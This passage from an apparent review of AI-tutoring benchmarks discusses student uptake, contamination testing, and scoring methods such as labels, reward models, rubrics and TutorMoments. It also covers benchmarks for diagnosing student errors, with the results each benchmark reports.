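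*Chatbot scaffolding* runs from 1 to 5 and measures how far the tutor guides the student instead of telling. (Some of the tutors were human.) A tutor scores high if it withholds the answer, targets the student's own mistake, asks a guiding question and gives a minimal hint. *Student uptake* measures how far the student goes along with this guidance. The judge gives each student turn a score *x* from 1 (simply follows) to 5 (rejects the tutor's approach), and Neagu and colleagues convert the average for each chat into

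u = (3 − x) / 2

so that +1 means the student always follows and −1 means the student always overrides. If a tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, a student who answers "less" gets +1 for that turn. One who ignores the question and asks something else gets −0.5.

| Type | Dataset | Students | Chats | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | MathDial | Simulated | 2,018 | 3.70 | 0.75 |
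| Benchmark | MathTutorBench | Mixed | 374 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| Benchmark | QATD2k | Real, school | 1,971 | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| Benchmark | PATS | Simulated | 1,920 | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| Tutoring chatbot | CoMTA | Real, school | 162 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Tutoring chatbot | RECIPE4U | Real, university | 417 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| Tutoring chatbot | StemChat | Real, university | 422 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | StudyChat | Real, university | 1,732 | 1.67 | −0.02 |
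| Ordinary chatbot | MathsChat | Real, university | 82 | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Mean uptake was 0.59 to 0.80 in the benchmarks, 0.30 to 0.68 in the chatbots designed to tutor, and about zero in the two ordinary chatbots. Neagu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks assume students are willing to follow the tutor, though real students often are not. They suggest one reason is that students face no social consequences for ignoring a chatbot, whereas ignoring a human tutor may seem rude.

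Simulated students cannot fully explain the higher uptake in the benchmarks, because QATD2k has real students and an uptake of 0.76. Its tutors are human, and in all four benchmarks the tutor opens the conversation with a question, whereas in the deployed chatbots the student opens it and decides what to ask. These differences may affect uptake. Age may matter too, since the four datasets with the lowest uptake all come from universities. CoMTA, the only deployed chatbot for school students, had an uptake of 0.68, but its conversations were selected as examples of effective use. The study is good evidence that benchmark conversations differ from those in deployed chatbots, but it cannot separate the effects of age, tutor and setting.

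Neagu and colleagues tested the judge's scaffolding scores on 550 pairs of replies that people had already labelled as better or worse, and it scored the better reply higher in 93.8% of them. To check its uptake scores, two people reviewed 282 chats along with the scores, and on average they agreed with 78.9% of the scores. This second check is fairly weak because people who see a score first may be inclined to accept it. Agreement was lowest on MathTutorBench, at 57.5%, where the raters found it hard to tell a student who simply follows from one who follows and adds an idea. Those two kinds of student score +1 and +0.5, so confusing them could not account for the gap between the benchmarks and the ordinary chatbots.

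Low uptake is not always bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the question may know better than the chatbot what is confusing. Others just want to finish their homework. Neagu and colleagues cannot tell these students apart with their measure, and they recommend that future benchmarks include information from outside the chat, such as the time spent on a task and earlier attempts.

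### Testing for contamination

An item is *contaminated* if it, or a close copy, was in the tested model's training data. Items can get there through copies of the benchmark, but also through blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out. Contamination can raise scores substantially. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, while a similar model trained only on clean data averaged 42.5%.

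Anyone can check whether test items are online by searching the web for them. Balepur and colleagues automated this by sending each question and its answer to a search engine and having a model judge whether the same item appeared in the results. The method agreed with human searches 71% of the time. Most of its errors were missed items, so its counts are probably too low. It found 45% of the MMLU questions online. Ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. The gap was smaller for a set of school science questions (90% against 87%). On maths questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, the models did worse on the items found online (74% against 79%).

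These comparisons cannot prove contamination. A question on the web may never have entered the training data, and the questions that people copy onto flashcards may be easier or harder than the others. Removing the items found online did not change the ranking of the ten models, and rankings also stayed the same on the rebuilt ImageNet.

Other tests check the model itself for signs that it has seen the items. One uses the items' order, which is arbitrary. If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than nearly all random shuffles, it has probably seen the file. A model that had never seen the file would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the published order above all of 999 shuffles. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that it misses items that the model saw one at a time or paraphrased. Paraphrased items also escape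 searches for matching text, yet they still raise scores.

Another test hides part of an item, such as a wrong option, and has the model fill it in. A correct answer suggests that the model memorized the item only if the missing part could not be guessed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this test to newly written questions and suggests that patterns in the options sometimes help models guess. Guessing is probably easier in education, where good wrong options are common mistakes. A model that has never seen a question on 1/2 + 1/3 could still guess that 2/5 is among the options.

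Builders can also prevent the problem by renewing the items regularly or keeping them private, as *FictionalQA* (2025) describes. Dated items also help, because readers can compare the dates with the end of a model's training data. Mao and colleagues' answers, for example, come from exams held in September and October 2025. Bean and colleagues say that model-written items need testing too, presumably because the model may reproduce questions it has seen. None of these measures helps if the tested model can find the answers on the web during the test, a risk that *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) raises for AI agents.

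### Questions to ask of an item set

- **Who wrote it?** The answer may differ for each part of an item. In *TutorCaseBench*, researchers documented the students, but a model wrote the students' lines and the rubrics. If one family of models writes the items and also judges the replies, there should be a check with a different family. *TutorCaseBench* includes one, and the results were consistent.
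- **For which students?** Useful details are age, country, language, subject, and whether the students ever resist. Mathematics is still the main subject of tutoring benchmarks, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) observes, so a high score may reveal little about help with an essay.
- **From what population did the builders sample it?** The answer determines how far a score generalizes. Mao and colleagues drew 16 answers to each problem at random from a pool of usable ones, so their results apply to students who sat those exams and whose answers were legible. EduBench's items are a sample of what GPT-4o writes when given a template. More of them would give a more precise estimate of how a model handles GPT-4o's questions, but not of how it handles students' questions.

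## Testing tutoring replies

In most tutoring benchmarks, each item is a conversation between a student and a tutor that stops just after the student has made a mistake, and the tested model writes the tutor's next turn. In the fraction example, the conversation would stop at 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5.

Scoring the reply is the hard part, because a tutor can respond well in many different ways. Some researchers counted how many words a reply shared with a real teacher's reply, but the scores were noisy. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* that even "Hello" can inflate such a score. Benchmark builders have since tried four other methods: people label the reply on named dimensions, a reward model gives it a single number, a judge applies a rubric written for that item, or teachers decide in advance what a good reply should do.

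### Labels on named dimensions

Maurya and colleagues built the MRBench benchmark from 192 mathematics conversations. 132 come from MathDial, where the student is simulated, and 60 come from Bridge, a collection of snippets from real online lessons. Each Bridge snippet includes a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's improved version. Seven models also replied to every conversation, bringing the total to 1,596 replies.

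Four annotators labelled the replies on eight dimensions. Each dimension has three possible labels, such as "yes", "to some extent" and "no", and the table gives the percentage of replies that received the desired one. The novice figures cover only the Bridge conversations.

| Dimension | Desired label | Novice tutor | Expert tutor | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | Yes | 43.3 | 76.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
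| Locates the mistake | Yes | 16.7 | 63.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Reveals the answer | No | 80.0 | 90.6 | 53.1 | 80.7 |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | Yes | 11.7 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Makes the next step clear | Yes | 1.7 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 74.5 |
| Fits what the student said before | Yes | 50.0 | 79.2 | 90.2 | 91.7 |
| Tone | Encouraging | 90.0 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 16.2 |
| Sounds natural | Yes | 35.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 |

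The main advantage of labels is that they show where a tutor is weak. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B identified the student's mistake equally often, but GPT-4 gave away the answer in 47% of its replies and was much less likely to make the next step clear.

Maurya and colleagues don't combine the dimensions into one score, and any combined score would depend on the weights. If all eight dimensions count equally, the expert tutor averages 79.0 and Llama-3.1-405B averages 76.2. If tone is left out, the expert drops to 77.1 and Llama rises to 84.7.

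The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science, but Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience. They argue that annotators need only understand the mathematics and judge a reply as a user of the tutor would. Two people labelled the same 40 conversations and agreed well (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.71), but experienced teachers might choose different labels.

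Labelling by hand also takes a lot of work, since every new model's replies need new labels. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to automate it. The organisers released 2,476 labelled replies, and more than 50 teams built programs to predict the labels of 1,547 others. Four tracks covered MRBench dimensions: identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. In a fifth track, the programs had to identify which tutor wrote each reply.

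The organisers ranked the teams by macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines how often a program is right when it gives the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages this over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The best scores were 0.718 for identifying the mistake, 0.709 for making the next step clear, 0.598 for locating the mistake and 0.583 for guidance. A program that always guessed the most common label would score between 0.22 and 0.28.

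The middle label caused much of the difficulty. When the organisers merged "to some extent" with "yes", the best scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92. The programs' labels differed from the annotators' on 37% of the human experts' replies but 20% of GPT-4's. A benchmark that relied on these programs would be less accurate for human experts' replies than for GPT-4's.

Identifying which tutor wrote a reply was much easier, with a best score of 0.970. Each tutor replied only once to a conversation, so some leading teams improved their guesses by elimination. Across all entries, programs still recognised each tutor 61% to 80% of the time. Models evidently have recognisable styles, so a program trained on labels might learn which styles are usually labelled "yes" instead of how to recognise good guidance.

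### A reward model

*MathTutorBench* scores replies with a reward model, a small model that its builders trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The benchmark has seven tasks in three groups:

- Mathematical expertise: solving a word problem, and breaking it into guiding questions.
- Understanding the student: deciding whether a solution is right, finding the first wrong step, and reaching the right answer despite a student's wrong one.
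- Teaching: writing the tutor's next turn, once with a short instruction to reply as an experienced teacher and once with a detailed list of good teaching behaviours.

Only the teaching tasks need the reward model. To make the training pairs, the builders counted how many desirable features each reply had, using MRBench's labels and MathDial's notes on what each teacher was trying to do. The reply with the higher count became the better one of the pair. Questions that probed the student's understanding usually won, and replies that contained part of the solution usually lost. Training then adjusts the reward *r* to reduce this loss:

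loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *m* is an optional margin. The loss shrinks as the better reply's reward rises above the worse one's.

The reward model gave the expert's reply a higher reward than the novice's in 84% of 482 Bridge conversations that were not in its training data. General-purpose judges picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching guidelines. Reward models for ordinary chat, which learn what people like in a chatbot's answers, did only slightly better than chance.

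The reward model is small enough to run quickly, and anyone can use it to score a new tutor in the same way, but its scores come without explanations. The test was also fairly easy because novices' replies in Bridge are often as vague as "this is a good try", and telling two strong models apart is probably harder.

### Why good solvers can be poor tutors

The table shows how often each of eight models solved the problems and its *win rate*, the share of its replies that got a higher reward than the human teacher's.

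| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, short instruction | Win rate, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SocraticLM-7B | 73% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ScienceTutor-7B | 62% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 0.64 | 0.63 |

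*MathTutorBench* describes a trade-off between expertise and teaching. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, which solved 88% of the problems but almost never beat the teacher. SocraticLM, the same model with further training as a tutor, had a much higher win rate (0.39) but solved only 73%. Across all eight models, however, the correlation between problems solved and win rate (with the short instruction) is about −0.06, which is too close to zero to show a trade-off.

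One likely reason is that a model trained to write complete solutions will do so even when it should be tutoring, and the reward model learned to give such replies lower scores. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. The detailed instruction raised its win rate from 0.50 to 0.82, so it could write replies that earn a high reward but often didn't by default.

Llama-3.2-3B's results raise a doubt about the reward model. This small model solved 60% of the problems, but only 13% when the conversation contained a student's wrong answer. Its win rate still equalled that of LearnLM, Google's version of Gemini for teaching. Apparently, a well-phrased question can earn a high reward even if the tutor can't tell whether the student's answer to it is right.

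*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between solving and teaching. It tests two versions of Qwen2.5 of the same size on KMP-Bench, its suite for mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. The mathematics version and the general version did about equally well on a series of increasingly hard problems (83.2% and 82.2%), but the mathematics version scored 30.8 for teaching and the general version 58.3.

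The teaching part of KMP-Bench consists of model-written conversations that stop before one of the tutor's turns. The tested model gets a description of the student and an instruction to apply one or two of six principles: challenge, explanation, modelling (working an example aloud), practice, questioning and feedback. A judge compares its reply with the original tutor turn on four general criteria and three for each principle, and the score is the percentage of wins.

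The judge's verdicts on 300 replies matched those of human experts for 89.8% of the criteria. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also wrote much of the material, which could bias the comparison. However, its own replies scored only 41.1, against 72.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scoring did not seem to favour them. The conversations average about nine exchanges, but the tested model writes only one turn of each. It has to continue from its own earlier turns only in a separate set of skills tests, such as the series of problems.

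### A rubric for each item

A reward model applies the same standard to every conversation. With a separate rubric for each item, an expert can set out what a good reply to this particular student would contain. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, used this method for 1,490 items in six science and mathematics subjects at high-school level. More than half of the items include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. There are three tasks:

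- Adaptive explanation: the student asks a follow-up question about an explanation, and the model clears up the confusion.
- Assessment and feedback: the model finds and explains the errors in a student's solution.
- Active learning support: the student is partway through a problem, and the model gives a hint.

The experts wrote 15,220 criteria in total, between 3 and 39 per item. A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and an ordinary one a weight of 1. Some serious faults, such as revealing the answer when the task is to give a hint, have a weight of −5. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which criteria apply to the reply, and the score is

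(sum of the weights of all criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive weights)

To check the judge, Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts rate each criterion for 250 of the items and took the majority verdict as correct. The judge's F1 was 0.82 on 1,900 critical criteria, while the best expert's was 0.91 on the 321 criteria that this person rated. The gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest, because 0.91 is the highest score among 69 experts and each expert's own vote is one of the three that decide the majority verdict. Measured by agreement with the other raters, the judge did slightly better than the average expert (0.78 against 0.75).

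Scores on TutorBench are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only the items on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a model would miss almost half of what ordinary students need.

Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard lists 27 models, and its newest dated entry is from March 2026. Muse Spark leads with 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro (56.6%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.7%) and GPT-5 (55.3%). The margins of error are about one point, so the order of the other three is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though 2.5 Pro was one of the five models used to select difficult items, which should have lowered its score.

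TutorBench scores a single reply, so anything a tutor leaves for the next turn counts as missing. This puts ChatGPT's study mode at a disadvantage. OpenAI designed it to promote deeper learning, and it often gives part of an explanation and ends with a question to the student. For this reason, Srinivasa and colleagues kept study mode out of the main ranking. It scored 46.9%, against 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. They also found that even its complete replies were shorter and met fewer criteria.

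Replies that cover everything at once generally score better on long rubrics, although some criteria reward conciseness. The experts also based the criteria on an ideal reply they had written, so a good reply that takes another approach can lose points.

### Fit to the moment

MRBench and MathTutorBench favour hints over answers in every conversation. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues object that the right amount of help depends on what the student needs at that point. They think the rubric from Google's LearnLM work comes closer, since it warns tutors against both giving answers away too quickly and withholding them unproductively, but they find it too vague about when to give an answer and when to withhold it.

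TutorMoments, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses transcripts of real one-to-one lessons with American students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers marked 1,536 moments at which the tutor had to choose between making the task easier (scaffolding) and pushing the student to think harder, which the benchmark calls rigor. Asking a student to explain a correct answer is an example of rigor. On average, three or four teachers described each moment in their own words. A model turned their descriptions into labels, and the benchmark treats the majority label as the right choice for that moment. The test uses 520 moments, half labeled scaffolding and half labeled rigor.

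The tested model reads the transcript up to the decision and takes over as the tutor for three turns, while another model plays the student for two. In the example from Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a tutor asked what 4/4 means, and the student repeated "four fourths". The real tutor then stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. The model instead asked the student to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and say what you have with all four.

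A judge describes what the tutor did, then converts the description into yes-or-no labels. These labels give three measures, which all depend on *over-scaffolding*, where the tutor does more of the thinking than the student needs.

- Appropriate scaffolding is the share of the 260 support moments in which the tutor scaffolds without over-scaffolding.
- Appropriate rigor is the share of the other 260 moments in which the tutor pushes for harder thinking without over-scaffolding.
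- Avoiding over-scaffolding is measured over all 520 moments.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explains the trade-off between support and rigor and warns against over-scaffolding and missed chances to challenge the student. Each cell below gives the plain-prompt score, then the detailed-prompt score.

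| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
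| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

The human scores do not show the best that human tutors can do. Ai2 had the teachers look for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample contains many of the tutors' lapses and relatively few of their good decisions. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students. The judge also missed about 45% of the pushes for rigor that the teachers had noted in the transcripts, so the tutors' score of 0.182 may be too low even for this sample. Ai2 says the results do not show that AI tutors outperform human teachers.

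With the plain prompt, the models helped too much and rarely challenged the student. A detailed prompt that spelled out the trade-off raised every score, most of all for rigor. This is useful for a school that can write its own prompt, but a student who types "Can you tutor me?" may get replies closer to those from the plain prompt. The detailed prompt also lists the faults that the judge looks for, so the higher scores partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. The models responded to the detailed prompt mostly by asking students to justify their answers, which they did 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors.

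A model can even score well without adapting to the student. At a support moment, a tutor who both scaffolds and pushes for rigor still passes, and the same is true at a rigor moment. A tutor who always does a little of each could therefore do well on all three measures. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the tutors' moves into types, such as giving hints or asking for reasons, and compared how often each type occurred in the two kinds of moment:

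D(S‖R) = Σ S(a) log(S(a) / R(a))

Here S(a) is the share of move type *a* at support moments and R(a) is its share at rigor moments. The result is zero if the tutor uses the same mix of moves in both. With the detailed prompt, the result barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.173 to 0.181), even though the model's scores rose sharply. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it more than doubled, from 0.143 to 0.310. These figures are rough because, according to Ai2's project page, *TutorMoments-Preview*, the paper's calculation used only about 50 moments of each kind and pulled every value towards zero.

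### One conversation, four methods

One conversation from the BEA 2025 test set shows how far the verdicts can differ. The student has to work out how much each of seven people gets from 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies if each "gets the same number of each dessert". The student first shares out the total and gets 6 of each, then, after a prompt from the tutor, divides each dessert separately and gets 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies. These numbers are right, but the student objects that they are not the same.

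GPT-4 replied that the answer was correct, explained that the three numbers did not have to be equal, repeated them and said "Good job!" Suppose another tutor tells the student that the three divisions are right and asks whether anyone gets more cookies than anyone else. Below, only the labels for GPT-4's reply come from annotators, and the other verdicts follow from each benchmark's rules.

| Method | GPT-4's explanation | The question about cookies |
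|---|---|---|
| Labels | "No" on all four dimensions | Probably "yes" for guidance and next step |
| Reward model | Probably low, as it contains the solution | Probably high |
| Item rubric, if the task is a hint | 9% | 100% |
| Item rubric, if the task is an explanation | 100% | 55% |
| Fit to the moment, if the student needs support | Pass, unless the judge finds over-scaffolding | Pass |
| Fit to the moment, if the student is ready for rigor | Fail, unless a later turn asks for reasoning | Fail, unless a later turn asks for reasoning |

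The percentages come from two short rubrics in TutorBench's style. Both give 5 points for confirming the divisions and 1 for an encouraging tone. The hint rubric adds 5 points for a question that leads the student to the meaning of "the same number" and subtracts 5 for stating the final numbers. GPT-4 states the numbers and doesn't ask such a question, so it gets (5 + 1 − 5)/11. The explanation rubric instead adds 5 points for explaining that the numbers can differ. The tutor who asks the question doesn't explain this and gets 6/11.

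The question about cookies could fail at a rigor moment because TutorMoments counts a pointed, guiding question as scaffolding. Asking the student to explain whether 6, 9 and 3 fit the wording would count as rigor. TutorMoments is also the only one of the four methods that considers the tutor's next turns. GPT-4 might have set a similar problem next or ended the lesson there.

The human expert's reply was not much better. The expert told the student that the question was confusing and that the answer should be 18, the total number of desserts per person. The annotators gave the reply a "yes" for locating the mistake and a "no" for guidance. Kochmar and colleagues found that this conversation was the hardest in the test set for the competing programs, and suggest that the ambiguous wording of the problem made it hard.

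### When giving the answer is right

Developers often tell AI tutors never to give the answer. This rule addresses a real problem, since GPT-4 gave the answer away in almost half of its MRBench replies. But a tutor can withhold the answer without teaching well. The novice tutors in MRBench withheld it in 80% of their replies, but only 12% of their replies gave correct guidance and only 2% made the next step clear. A benchmark that tested only whether tutors withhold the answer would rank these novices above GPT-4.

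Sometimes the student needs to be told something. In the picnic problem, for example, no further arithmetic would reveal what "the same number" was supposed to mean. Students also need to be told definitions and conventions, such as what the bottom number of a fraction stands for.

In one TutorMoments transcript, a student needs help with a question about 432 − 175, and the tutor works through several number lines, asking questions along the way. A teacher who reviewed the lesson complained that the tutor did most of the thinking but never said directly that you can subtract by adding up. By this teacher's standard, the tutor should have stated the method and then left more of the work to the student.

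Training a model to tutor may make it too reluctant to show students how something is done. On KMP-Bench, LearnLM-2.0-Flash won 77.3% of the comparisons on challenge and 73.5% on questioning, but only 42.7% on explanation and 24.9% on modelling. The general version of Qwen2.5 won 71.5% on modelling. Perhaps LearnLM asked questions even when the instruction was to demonstrate. Shi and colleagues also classed about a quarter of the mistakes made by mainstream models such as DeepSeek-V3 as evasion, where the tutor offers something tangential instead of addressing what the student needs.

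The reward model in *MathTutorBench* would probably mark down a good direct answer in any of these cases, because it was trained on pairs in which the reply with solution steps was usually the less preferred one. TutorBench handles this better because its experts can limit the penalty for revealing the answer to cases where the student should get a hint. TutorMoments treats explaining a step as legitimate support unless the student could have managed without it. Teachers make that judgement, and they were unanimous on only about two thirds of the moments.

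Since hints can do harm after repeated failures, a builder can test directly whether a model switches from hints to the answer, using two conversations. One ends when a child first answers 2/5, and the other ends after three failed hints. The model should withhold the answer in the first and give it in the second, so a model that always or never gives the answer would fail one of them.

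## Testing the diagnosis and correction of student errors

Tutors have to understand a mistake before they can help with it. Tutoring benchmarks mostly score this understanding only from the wording of a reply. Other benchmarks test it more directly, usually under the name "error correction", which covers four abilities: noticing that work is wrong, locating the step that went wrong, naming the misconception behind it, and giving a correction the student can use.

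*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a library of wrong rules that students are known to follow, includes an algebra error that shows how the four can differ. A student asked to evaluate √(x² + 25) at x = 8 splits the root into √x² + √25, simplifies this to x + 5 and answers 13. The correct answer is √89, or about 9.4.

| Ability | What the model has to produce | How it can pass this and fail the next |
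|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 13 is wrong | It solves the problem itself and compares answers, without reading the steps |
| Locating | The mistake is in splitting the root | It finds the first line that differs from its own solution, but calls it a careless slip |
| Naming | The student takes the root of a sum to be the sum of the roots | It states the misconception, then only writes out the solution with √89 |
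| Correcting | Something that shows why the rule fails, such as √(9 + 16) = 5 but 3 + 4 = 7 | – |

A model can also solve the problem itself and show the student the correct answer without locating or naming the error.

### Noticing and locating

If a benchmark for noticing student errors contains only wrong answers, a model can score well by calling every answer wrong. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in five fairly small models. Two of its three datasets, including a sample from the BEA 2025 competition, contained only incorrect student responses. On these, all five models scored better when they read the whole conversation instead of just the student's last message. In the third dataset, MathDial, three quarters of the responses were correct, and all five models scored worse with the whole conversation.

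The extra context made the models more likely to answer "incorrect". On average, the share of "incorrect" verdicts rose from 56% to 80%, and the share of correct work they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%. Even when given only the last message, no model was more than 63% accurate on MathDial, where always answering "correct" would have been about 75% accurate.

Handwriting adds another difficulty. *DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,030 images of students' handwritten answers to school mathematics problems, with teachers' questions and answers about each. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on these images and found that they did worst on questions about correctness and errors. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student put the decimal point in the right place, some models did barely better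 than guessing.

The models also had more trouble describing wrong work than correct work. On plain questions about what an image contained, accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower when the student had made an error, even when Lucy and colleagues compared answers to the same problem. Messy images could have caused this gap, so one of the researchers redrew 336 of them neatly. Scores generally rose, but the gap remained.

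A more likely cause is that models fill in the solution they expect. One student drew 12 squares to represent cups of paint, and a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. When four of the models misdescribed erroneous work, 29% to 35% of their answers matched what most students with correct solutions had done. Misreading is only part of the problem. Giving the models a teacher's written description of the image raised their scores on questions about errors, but they still scored lower on these than on other questions without a description.

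Other benchmarks score the stages of diagnosis and correction separately. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on detecting, locating and correcting errors in over 2,200 handwritten solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had the best correction rate, at 77%. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, so real mistakes may be harder. *MathAgent* (2025) uses 2,500 questions with real wrong answers, and at least three education specialists agreed on the faulty step and the type of error in each. It includes only the most common wrong answer to each question, so it leaves out unusual mistakes.

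A correct mark is weak evidence that a model has read a student's work properly. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) examined 1,334 handwritten solutions to university electrical circuit problems and found many misreadings that did not affect the mark because the rubric did not cover the misread part.

### Naming the misconception

The simplest way to test whether a model can name the misconception behind an error is to have it choose from a list. Lee and colleagues gave five models 220 examples of student errors and a list of 55 misconceptions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 54.5% of the time, far above the 1.8% expected from guessing. Mistral-7B had the highest score for noticing errors on MathDial but scored at most 25.5% on naming them with any prompt. Five models are too few to establish how the two abilities are related, but a good score for noticing errors does not guarantee a good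 score for naming them.

Chen and colleagues test whether models can diagnose an error without a list of errors to choose from. A model sees one wrong solution and has to predict the same student's answer to a new problem. For example, if the student who answered 13 above is asked how far someone is from the start, in a straight line, after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the model should predict 11. Nine models solved 66% of the problems correctly, but predicted the student's answer only 40% of the time when the second problem took a different form from the first. Accuracy rose by 3 to 15 points when the models saw the student's steps as well as the answer.

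Chen and colleagues also described the misconception in words to three of the larger models and had them apply it. The models got 47.5% right, about the same as when they had to work out the misconception from an example (49.3%). Much of the difficulty is therefore probably in following a wrong rule. A model that has learned to produce correct mathematics may return to the correct method.

Each of the library's 101 wrong rules is a short program, so a benchmark builder can generate as many new items as needed, each with an exact answer key. But the imagined student applies the rule every time, and real students are unlikely to be so consistent.

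Some models may hold more information about misconceptions than is apparent from their answers. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six small models as the models processed questions from Eedi, a mathematics benchmark that links wrong answer options to misconceptions. The classifiers identified the right category out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always choosing the most common category. The researchers note that this shows the information is present, but not that the models use it.

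### Whether a diagnosis changes the help

Lee and colleagues tested whether tutors use a diagnosis when they have one. A model tutored a simulated student who had a known misconception, and the student then tried a new problem. The student solved it in 76.6% of cases when the tutor had the right diagnosis, 80.8% when the tutor had a wrong diagnosis of the same general type, and 78.5% when the tutor had no diagnosis. The differences were not statistically significant.

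Simulation made this experiment possible, since giving tutors wrong diagnoses could harm real students, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after almost any tutoring, although it solved only 6.6% of the problems without help. Either way, a high success rate in such a test is not evidence that the tutor understood the mistake.

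The success rate also depended heavily on how Lee and colleagues scored the student's final answer. In a separate set of 2,250 conversations, a program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% as successes, while a judge that also gave credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning counted 81.3%. On 100 of the clearer conversations, human raters counted 88% as successes, close to the judge's 89% but far from the program's 52%.

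### Grammar correction and F0.5

Grammatical error correction is the oldest of these benchmark tasks, with widely used test sets from 2014 and 2019. The model receives a learner's sentence and returns a corrected version. A program, usually one called ERRANT, compares the two and splits the difference into *edits*, such as changing "start" to "starts". It does the same with a human expert's correction, called the reference, and counts the edits that match. Three numbers follow:

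- Precision (P) is the share of the model's edits that are in the reference.
- Recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the model made.
- F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R), which combines the two and gives more weight to precision, because a false correction can teach a learner a wrong rule.

Suppose a model proposes 10 edits, 8 of which match edits in the reference, and the reference has 16 edits in total. Precision is 8/10 = 0.8, recall is 8/16 = 0.5, and F0.5 is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A model with the two values reversed (precision 0.5, recall 0.8) would score about 0.54.

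The two unmatched edits may be good alternatives to two of the reference's edits. Each one then lowers the score twice, once for making an edit that is not in the reference and once for missing the one that is. If a teacher accepted both alternatives, precision would be 10/10 and recall 10/16, which gives an F0.5 of 0.89.

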